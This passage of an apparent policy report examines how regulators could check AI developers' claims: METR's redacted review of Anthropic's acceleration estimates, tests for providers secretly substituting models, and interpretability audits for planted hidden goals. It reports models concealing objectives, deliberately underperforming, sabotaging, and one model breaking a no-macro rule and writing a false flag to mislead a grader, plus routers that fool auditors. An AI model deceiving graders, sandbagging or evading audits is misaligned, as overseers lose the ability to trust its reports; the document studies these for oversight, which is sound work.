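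When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The estimate also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared recent progress with one nineteen-month period. If the fastest sustained rate was 10 per cent higher than the rate in that period, a ratio of 1.9 would become about 1.7.

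Adding company records of recent unreleased models' scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. No customer could have obtained those scores by testing. The scores of unreleased models also make it hard to argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue this. He also writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful reading of the data a less likely explanation.

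The pace of progress can double for reasons other than AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. Taken literally, that means AI raised the pace from 1 to 1.8 and other factors added the remaining 0.2. If the overall pace had risen to 1.3 instead, AI's contribution would have brought it to about 1.2, and if it had risen to 3, to 2.6. A company could therefore accept METR's central estimates and still write in good faith that AI speeds up its research by less than a factor of two. It could still have crossed a threshold like Anthropic's, which requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling.

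Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number in informal Slack polls, answering on average that the best internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra uses a rough calculation to show that it need not contradict the lower figure. AI progress comes from better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast.

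Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If computing power matters as much as their labour and its supply stays the same, the rate at which they improve methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, and arrives at about ten after accounting for good ideas getting harder to find. All of these assumptions are very uncertain.

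### What the redactions leave for the reader

METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. According to Cotra, the redacted material includes METR's reasons for believing that AI is causing most of the continuing acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, it includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

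Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is believable, since competitors would like to know which parts of research AI speeds up most, and people who worry about the pace of AI have their own reasons for not wanting that knowledge to spread. But Anthropic could give the same reason for hiding almost any awkward fact about how fast it is moving, and an outsider cannot tell whether it has done so. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, Brinsa writes, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Confidentiality is a much weaker reason for withholding the evidence from a regulator who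 must keep it secret.

A reader of the public version can still conclude that some acceleration is likely, because all of METR's estimates from the benchmark index are above 1. The published trend does not establish a doubling, because the plausible estimates go as low as 1.1. The reader has to trust METR about the doubling, and even more about AI's share of it. There are some reasons to do so. METR took no payment, had already criticised Anthropic's reports in public, and indicated where the redactions mattered. McCandlish, who knows the company from the inside, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

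Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled the question either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remain significantly uncertain about it. A regulator with the complete files would still have to judge how to interpret them.

### Why most of the cases come from one company

Almost all of these discrepancies concern Anthropic, but that doesn't mean its claims are less reliable than other companies'. Anthropic publishes long risk reports and has let METR compare them with private material, which gives reviewers more chances to find mistakes. Outside review was still partly optional. Mowshowitz noted in August, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, could have requested an external review of the risk report but had not.

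Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in giving METR access for the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. Except where the report notes otherwise, METR considered no redacted information important to its conclusions. But the pilot assessed one particular risk, so finding no problem would not show that a company's press releases or system cards match its records. METR also published no comparison of OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 with the company's files, so the lack of any known discrepancy does not show that those answers were accurate.

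## Can a regulator tell whether the model tested is the model in use?

Northmere's claim that it is releasing the model it tested could stop being true a week after launch. Customers use most large models over the internet, and the company can change the model on its servers without telling anyone. An audit covers only the system the auditor examined, so it no longer applies once the company replaces that system.

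### What can change after an audit

The company can swap the weights for a later snapshot from training, or for a smaller, cheaper model. It can also keep the model but store each weight in fewer bits (quantisation). A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version needs fewer chips. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the company has to round nearly every weight. The rounded model usually gives similar but not identical answers.

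A company can also change the system people use without changing the model's weights. It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions it puts before each conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company periodically updates the prompt in its consumer apps, but the updates don't apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. A regulator who tests through the API is therefore testing a slightly different system from the one in the apps. A company can also add or remove filters that block certain requests, or install a router that sends easy questions to a cheaper model.

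A model's behaviour can change by accident. For 56.5 hours in August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests because the company had botched an upgrade of the software that runs the model. Anthropic says it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number (Willison, 2025), but a check of the weights would have missed this fault, which was in the software around them. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the claim to verify as covering not only the weights but also the model family, the version, the numerical precision, the settings for generating text, and how the service handles things like tool calls.

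There is also evidence that some resellers deliberately substitute other models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. They tested 24 offerings from three of these services. Eleven failed a check that identifies models from their answers to special prompts, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Harmfulness scores were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so a safety test run through a reseller could badly understate or overstate the official model's harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues caution that their check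 supports a finding of substitution but doesn't prove it. Most of the resellers they identified were individuals who hid their identity, so the results are weak evidence of how often AI developers themselves substitute models.

### The Volkswagen parallel

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected the official laboratory test from signs such as the wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. The software ran the full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

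A company that hosts a model could do something similar with a router. Wu and colleagues describe a provider that examines each request, sends suspected audit questions to the genuine model, and sends the rest to a cheaper one. If the auditor uses a published set of questions, the provider needs only a list of them to recognize the audit.

The parallel with Volkswagen fails in several ways, however. Researchers exposed the company's emissions by driving its cars with measuring equipment on board, and the company could not observe these tests. A hosted model stays on the company's servers, so testers have to send every prompt there. The researchers could also compare the exhaust with a legal limit, but nothing measurable in a page of text reveals which model wrote it. Volkswagen's engineers set out to cheat, while most changes to an AI service are ordinary maintenance. A model may also behave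 differently when it detects a test, even if nobody at the company designed it to.

### Comparing outputs

A regulator without access to the servers can still compare the live service's replies with those from a genuine copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of testing whether two sets of samples come from the same source.

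In the main test, the auditor uses 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article in one of five languages, which the model has to continue. The auditor collects an average of ten replies per prompt from the genuine copy and ten from the service. Both run at the same nonzero temperature, so even two replies from the same model will usually differ.

The auditor then compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same character. Suppose two replies from the genuine copy agree in 120 positions on average, two from the service agree in 140, and one from the genuine copy and one from the service agree in 100. The distance between the two sets is 120 + 140 − 2 × 100 = 60. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal, so the distance would be close to zero.

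The auditor can estimate how large a distance chance alone could produce by shuffling all the replies into two random groups and recalculating the distance, say 1,000 times. The service fails if the real distance is larger than 99 per cent of the shuffled ones. A service that is using the tested model has a 1 per cent risk of failing by chance.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Eleven deviated from Meta's weights. The test has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, so chance alone would produce less than one failure among 31 on average. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao's co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies tested, and its services passed. The paper discloses the connection and reports that no provider learned the results before publication.

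All of Perplexity's services failed. One of them was about as far from the genuine Llama 3 8B as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its replies were less varied than the genuine model's, which could be due to a different model or just a different temperature. As Wu and colleagues point out, a test on text alone can show that a service doesn't match the reference, but not which part changed or whether the change was intentional.

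The test also weakens quickly when the provider replaces only some of the replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed replies from an 8-bit version of a model with genuine ones, and the test did no better than chance when 20 per cent came from the 8-bit version. Other methods couldn't reliably detect quantisation even when it affected every reply. Classifiers trained to tell the original model's text from the quantised model's were right about half the time. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17 per cent and its 8-bit version 77.84. Asking the model what it is doesn't help, because a provider can put a false name in the system prompt. The probabilities a model assigns to each word are much more revealing, but not every provider discloses them.

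Prompts with many plausible answers are better for detecting a substituted model than prompts with predictable answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an experiment on a 4-bit version of a very small model, in which the test flagged 42 per cent of replies to an open-ended prompt but only 6 per cent of replies to a more predictable one. The false-alarm rate was about 5 per cent, so the second prompt was almost useless.

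*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) presents a test for whether a provider is answering some requests with a different model, while allowing for honest differences between providers. A different temperature or system prompt shifts all of a service's replies together, whereas a substitute model adds individual replies that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The auditor runs the claimed model on every reply to calculate how surprising the text is, adjusts for one overall temperature, and counts the replies that still exceed the expected surprise by more than three standard deviations.

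Across 26 honest services, *API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 per cent. When a tenth of the replies were substituted, it caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test caught nothing in the two set-ups where TokenRhythm tried it. But *API-TAIL* also caught nothing in one set-up, even with 400 requests, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. A regulator would be especially concerned about that kind of change, because a developer is more likely to swap in another version of its own model than a competitor's.

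For a model with public weights, the regulator can run these tests without anyone's cooperation. For a closed model like Tern 4, it needs a reference to compare the service with. Gao and colleagues suggest that an auditor can compare a service with its earlier output, so a regulator could save thousands of replies during the pre-release audit for this purpose. But Northmere's servers would have received those prompts, so the company could detect them if they were sent again. To use fresh prompts, the regulator would need continued access to the tested model, perhaps through a sealed copy that Northmere could not alter.

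### Proving which weights produced a reply

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A company that publishes a hash of its model's weights therefore commits itself to those weights without revealing them. But Northmere could publish the hash of the audited weights and use different weights to answer customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, recommend that investigators with full access hash and sign the weights they collect, but list proving the model version to outsiders as an open problem.

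A regulator can use a cryptographic proof of inference to check that the committed weights produced a particular output. A zero-knowledge proof allows this check without revealing the weights.

An older technique makes it possible to check a huge calculation without repeating it. A language model's computation is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company says that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C, and each has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the calculation the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of 10,000 numbers, r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times r. That takes only 300 million multiplications, and if C is wrong anywhere, almost every choice of r will expose the error. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random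 checks, which also cover the other steps of the calculation and can keep the weights secret.

Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. In 2024 zkLLM took under fifteen minutes to prove a single run of a language model with up to 13 billion weights, according to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The same year, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published ZkAudit, which uses such proofs for a whole audit. The company commits to its training data as well as its weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and then answers auditors' questions with further proofs. The researchers demonstrated ZkAudit on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

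In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the provider first takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, which is enough for roughly 16 million requests. One H100, a data-centre chip, then handles about 110 tokens per second. In the same report, the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a regulator can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor without the weights.

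*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number. But producing a proof still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, so a company would be unlikely to do it for every reply.

A regulator might not need a proof for every reply. Suppose Northmere secretly uses a different model for 1 per cent of its replies, and the regulator picks 300 replies at random and demands proof that the audited model produced each one. The chance that at least one came from the other model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The regulator must pick the replies after Northmere has sent them, because otherwise the company could use the audited model only for the replies it knew would be checked.

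FlashProve can't yet support such a spot check very well. Solberg, who developed a competing system, explains that by default each proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next token. A substitute model could easily choose the same one. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Most services choose tokens partly at random, and FlashProve does not check that choice. If a company cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply.

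The proof also requires a special version of the model. Ordinary models use decimal arithmetic with rounding, and their results can vary slightly between chips or with the number of requests a chip handles at once. FlashProve uses whole numbers, so the same input always gives the same result. This version's most likely next token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. A company would have to serve the whole-number version to customers, and the regulator would have to audit it.

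Solberg's Sable also uses whole numbers, but it proves the entire reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. It proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove replies from services as companies run them, with ordinary arithmetic and random word choice. So far this is practical only for small models. Proving one run of a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

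The same technique can prove a benchmark score. FlashProve's restriction to one token matters less on a multiple-choice test, where each answer is a single letter. If each of 300 questions fills the 1,024-token limit, one H100 would need about 47 minutes to prove all the answers. The regulator could then confirm the score without seeing the weights or trusting the company's staff, though the proofs would not show whether the model had learned the questions in training.

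A flaw in the proof system could let a company pass off a false proof as valid. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

### Attestation by hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which protects the programs and data inside it from the rest of the computer. The chip can produce a signed statement of what is running there, a process called attestation. Attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof of the calculation, but the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

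As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software it loads. The serving software can then hash the weights. The chip signs these hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those recorded during the audit. The software in the sealed area must also sign each reply or hold the key to the encrypted connection. Otherwise the company could show the regulator a machine running the audited model and answer customers from another.

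Cai and colleagues measured how much the trusted environment slowed Llama 3 8B on one H100. With 64 requests at once, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or by less than 3 per cent. With a single request it fell by about 15 per cent, but commercial services normally handle many at once.

The company must have suitable chips and agree to provide the attestations. The regulator must also be able to inspect the serving software, because a matching hash shows only that the code hasn't changed. If the audited software contained a router that could send some requests to another model, the attestation would be correct even though the customer might get a response from that model.

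Companies are developing this technology mainly to protect their weights and their customers' data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research with the security firm Pattern Labs on keeping data readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a separate server in that scheme releases the decryption keys only if the measurements taken at start-up match the expected ones. Anthropic called the work "just a sketch of our research".

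A regulator has to guard against cheating by the company itself, which may have physical control of the machines. noze reports that NVIDIA, which makes the H100, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its guarantee. The company's own engineers may already have the access needed to attempt one, whereas a thief would have to break into the data centre. A regulator that relied on attestation would therefore also need some control over the hardware, such as seals, cameras or surprise inspections.

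### Identity and safety

None of these methods shows whether a model is safe. If Tern 4 had a hidden goal that the auditors missed, even perfect proof that customers were getting the tested model would not reveal that goal. Constantin reports that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips are running approved models, but the decision to approve a model has to rest on other evidence.

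Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour. A regulator could not use a proof about the weights alone to distinguish Claude Fable 5.1 from Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. For an audit of Fable to apply to the service on sale, the company would also have to commit to the filters and the system prompt, and prove that it used them.

A different fingerprint shows that the model has changed, but not whether it has become less safe. The fingerprint changes completely whether the company has fixed a minor fault or removed the model's training against helping with weapons. A regulator therefore needs a rule for which changes require a new audit. Comparing the outputs of the two versions gives some idea of how much the model has changed, but the new version could answer ordinary prompts almost as before and a few dangerous ones very differently.

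## Can inspecting a model's internals find a hidden property?

A regulator with white-box access could search Tern 4's weights and activations for a hidden goal. Researchers have built several tools for this and tested them on models in which they had planted goals or habits. The tools sometimes find the planted goal or habit, but clever prompting has often worked better.

### Tools for reading activations

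To build a probe that detects lies, an auditor records the activations in one layer of the model for replies already labelled honest or dishonest. Suppose the layer has only two units, whose activations average 1 and 4 when the model replies honestly and 3 and 2 when it lies. Subtracting the second number from the first gives −3 for the average honest reply and 1 for the average lie, so the auditor could treat any score above −1 as a lie. A new reply with activations of 2.5 and 2 scores 0.5, so the probe flags it. Real layers have thousands of units, and a computer calculates the weight for each one.

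Probes need so little computation that an auditor can run them on every word a model writes. But a probe covers only the property the auditor chose, and it may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied the lies in its training examples, such as their subject. Its accuracy can also drop on new kinds of lies.

A sparse autoencoder is more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions, or patterns of activation, and describes the activations at each word as a sum of as few of them as possible. Suppose the list includes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (3, 4) equal 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third alone, and training favours the shorter description. Each direction is a candidate feature, something the model may represent. To interpret it, researchers read the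 texts in which it is strongest and write a label. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), labelling is the slowest and least reliable stage, and a label that fits one set of texts may fail on another.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to promote a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse, or to pursue one of two other odd objectives. Sparse autoencoders then produced features that were most strongly activated by texts such as "signature mousse cakes". Across the tests, such features were on average 5 to 22 times as active when the model was pursuing its objective as in harmless conversations. But the researchers gave the autoencoders transcripts in which the model was already recommending the mousse, so an auditor with those transcripts could have found the promotion by reading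 them.

Steering means changing a model's activations to see how its output changes. The auditor runs the model on contrasting prompts and subtracts the average activations for one set from those for the other to get a direction. In the two-unit example, the average honest reply minus the average lie is (−2, 2). Adding half of that to the suspicious reply's activations of 2.5 and 2 gives 1.5 and 3, which the probe would score as honest. If the model now gives truthful answers more often, the direction affects its honesty rather than just being correlated with it. The auditor should also try a random direction of the same size, because any large change can disturb a model's output.

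The newest tools put activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations at a single word and writes a short description of them. The other reads only the description and tries to recover the original activations. Training rewards the verbaliser when the recovery is accurate. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 is perfect recovery, the systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

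Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the descriptions from the end of the first already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the couplet with "rabbit". But one description also referred to somebody "wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the verbaliser could in principle use words as a code that identifies the activations without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) reports that a verbaliser researchers had started off on implausible claims scored 0.68 for recovery by the end of training, against 0.70 for a normal one. A high recovery score is therefore poor evidence that a description is accurate.

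There is some evidence that the normal descriptions carry meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them and translated them into French, and recovery suffered only slightly, which would be surprising if the exact words were a code. Deleting true claims about the text also harmed recovery more than deleting false ones. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once, so the researchers read the descriptions for repeated themes. However, they could check only claims about the text in front of the model, because nobody knows the correct answers for claims about what the model was "thinking".

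The verbaliser may also just be guessing the nearby text and rewording it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on twelve models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, even though the verbalisers had never seen these altered models. The verbalisers can't have copied the word, because it never appeared in the text. But the models did give hints, so it might have been possible to guess the word from the text alone.

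### The hidden-objective game

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden property in a model and other teams try to find it. Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained their model to secretly aim for high scores from its reward model, a second model that scores replies during training. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the set-up, the training data included invented documents about an academic paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal what it was doing. An auditor might easily notice one of these odd habits, but had to find the aim behind all of them to win.

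*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which three of four teams found a model's hidden property. The winning teams had the model's weights and its training data, while the team that could only send prompts failed, as Goyal and colleagues note. Because the winners had both, the game can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

Experiments with AI agents as auditors help to separate the two. A human team knows the answer after playing once, but researchers can restart an agent as often as they like and give it different tools each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won the Marks game 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to get stuck on their first ideas, so the company ran many at once and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42 per cent. Searching the training data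 and using interpretability tools were both key to winning.

Even the interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, may have worked mainly as a way of searching the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents in the earlier experiments succeeded when the autoencoder was trained on the same data as the model, including the invented Oxford documents, but failed when it was trained on data without those documents.

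Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both a sparse autoencoder and a verbaliser on generic text for their own test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents unable to search the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the verbaliser and less than 3 per cent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

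So the weights alone can reveal a planted motive, though these agents failed about six times out of seven. They also had help that a regulator might not have, because the researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on the same game had found signs of the motive. Verbalisers trained on a later layer produced text about individual biases but not about reward models in general. An auditor of a new model would have to try several layers and train a verbaliser for each.

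The training data made the game much easier. Agents with only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the answer almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the data, which mostly looked through the later stages of training. The human teams in 2025 therefore probably succeeded more because of the data than because of the weights. A regulator has reason to ask for both, but Northmere's training data might contain no document that describes Tern 4's goal, because a goal could also develop if training happened to reward it.

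### AuditBench

One game with one model is weak evidence of which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test them on 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. The models cover 14 behaviours, with two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to disclose it. The behaviours range from constant flattery, which is obvious, to a slight preference for Russia's interests that appears only when the model discusses policy.

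The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. The researchers tried 13 set-ups and ran 16 investigations per model in each, for a total of more than 11,000. After each investigation the agent made ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them was right. This standard is generous, because a regulator could hardly accuse a company based on ten guesses.

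| Extra tool | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

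The three most effective tools work without reading the weights or activations. They take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned not to reveal the hidden property. For example, some models had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent made such a model write the user's side of a conversation, the model generated users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 investigations for one model and 14 of 16 for another. None of the internal tools helped detect this behaviour. Many services control the format of the conversation, so an ordinary customer's account may not allow these methods.

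Internal tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but having the models continue plain text raised it to 86.6 per cent. With the stronger training against confessing, agents using internal tools scored 3 to 4 points lower than agents that could only chat. In the hardest group, where the models had also learned from example conversations instead of documents, no tool added more than 2.1 points. The Marks model had also learned partly from invented documents, so that game may have made internal inspection look more effective than it usually is.

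A tool that produced good evidence in a separate test did not always help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, a model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering models towards honesty hindered the agents, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agents wasted time following these up.

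In other cases, clues from a model's internals were enough to find the hidden property. When an agent investigated models with a planted bias against AI regulation, it found the bias in only 1 of 16 investigations by chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about specific laws, and found the bias in 8 of 16. With an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it found the bias in 14. But it found the bias in 15 by forcing the first words of the model's reply, again without inspecting the internals.

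Anthropic has also tested its ordinary behavioural audit without internal inspection. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a human researcher then correctly sorted all five models within two hours. The automated report alone identified only one saboteur, because averaging across transcripts obscured clear evidence in individual ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so this was much easier than finding a concealed goal.

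### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, in which wrongly flagging a harmless model also counted as a mistake. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two deliberately did worse on some tests than they could, and three were harmless but had odd habits or other features that might look suspicious. The auditors had the weights and 160 person-hours, but they classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and were confident that only Cedar should be released, although it was one of the two that were deliberately underperforming.

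The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. This time they correctly judged Cedar and one of the harmless models, but still got three out of five wrong. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5 correct answers.

Probes for deception did better than reading transcripts. They gave correct warnings about one of the underperforming models on many tests, and the auditors would have made somewhat better predictions if they had relied on the probes more. But the probes also raised false alarms, some triggered by a habit of using double negatives. The auditors didn't trust the scores because they had trouble interpreting them and deciding what a normal score looked like. Taylor and colleagues looked at more techniques after the game, including sparse autoencoders, and found no strong evidence that these would have changed the result. One team and ten models,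 counting a practice round, are too few to reliably estimate how often such audits fail.

### Tests from late 2026

Later experiments have concentrated on verbalisers. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that before a model had written anything, a verbaliser could reveal what researchers had trained the model to do. The most informative activations came from before the user's prompt. This would help a regulator, who could look for a planted objective without guessing which question brings it out.

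Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to test whether descriptions of activations can reveal things a model has picked up but can't report. They asked it for the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. It usually answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was even more accurate from the text alone. So for some questions, an auditor with a stronger model may not need the activations.

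Bazzani and Mossing also gave the small model multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, and used the descriptions to judge whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. Longer training and improvements to the verbaliser didn't make these judgements better. They cite related work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several internal tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This matters for Northmere's claim because saying that a model has a goal partly means saying what it would do in other circumstances. A verbaliser might find that Tern 4 represents the idea of gaining power, but the model could have that idea only because it was summarising a political novel.

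### Inspection before release

Anthropic now inspects models' internals in its own audits before release. In one case from the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model had instructions to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false, but could not rule out a careless mistake. The verbaliser described the line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing of the kind in its output.

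According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers used verbalisers during Claude Opus 4.8's training to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading.

Inspection can also provide evidence of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of it in Claude Opus 4.6 on 26 per cent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 16 per cent in a test of whether the model would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, although the model never mentioned being tested. It was less than 1 per cent in real conversations. As expected, the measure tended to fall when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test. They warn that the percentages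 are useful only for comparisons, because a transcript counted if any of 50 randomly chosen words gave a sign, and checking a different number of words would have produced a different percentage.

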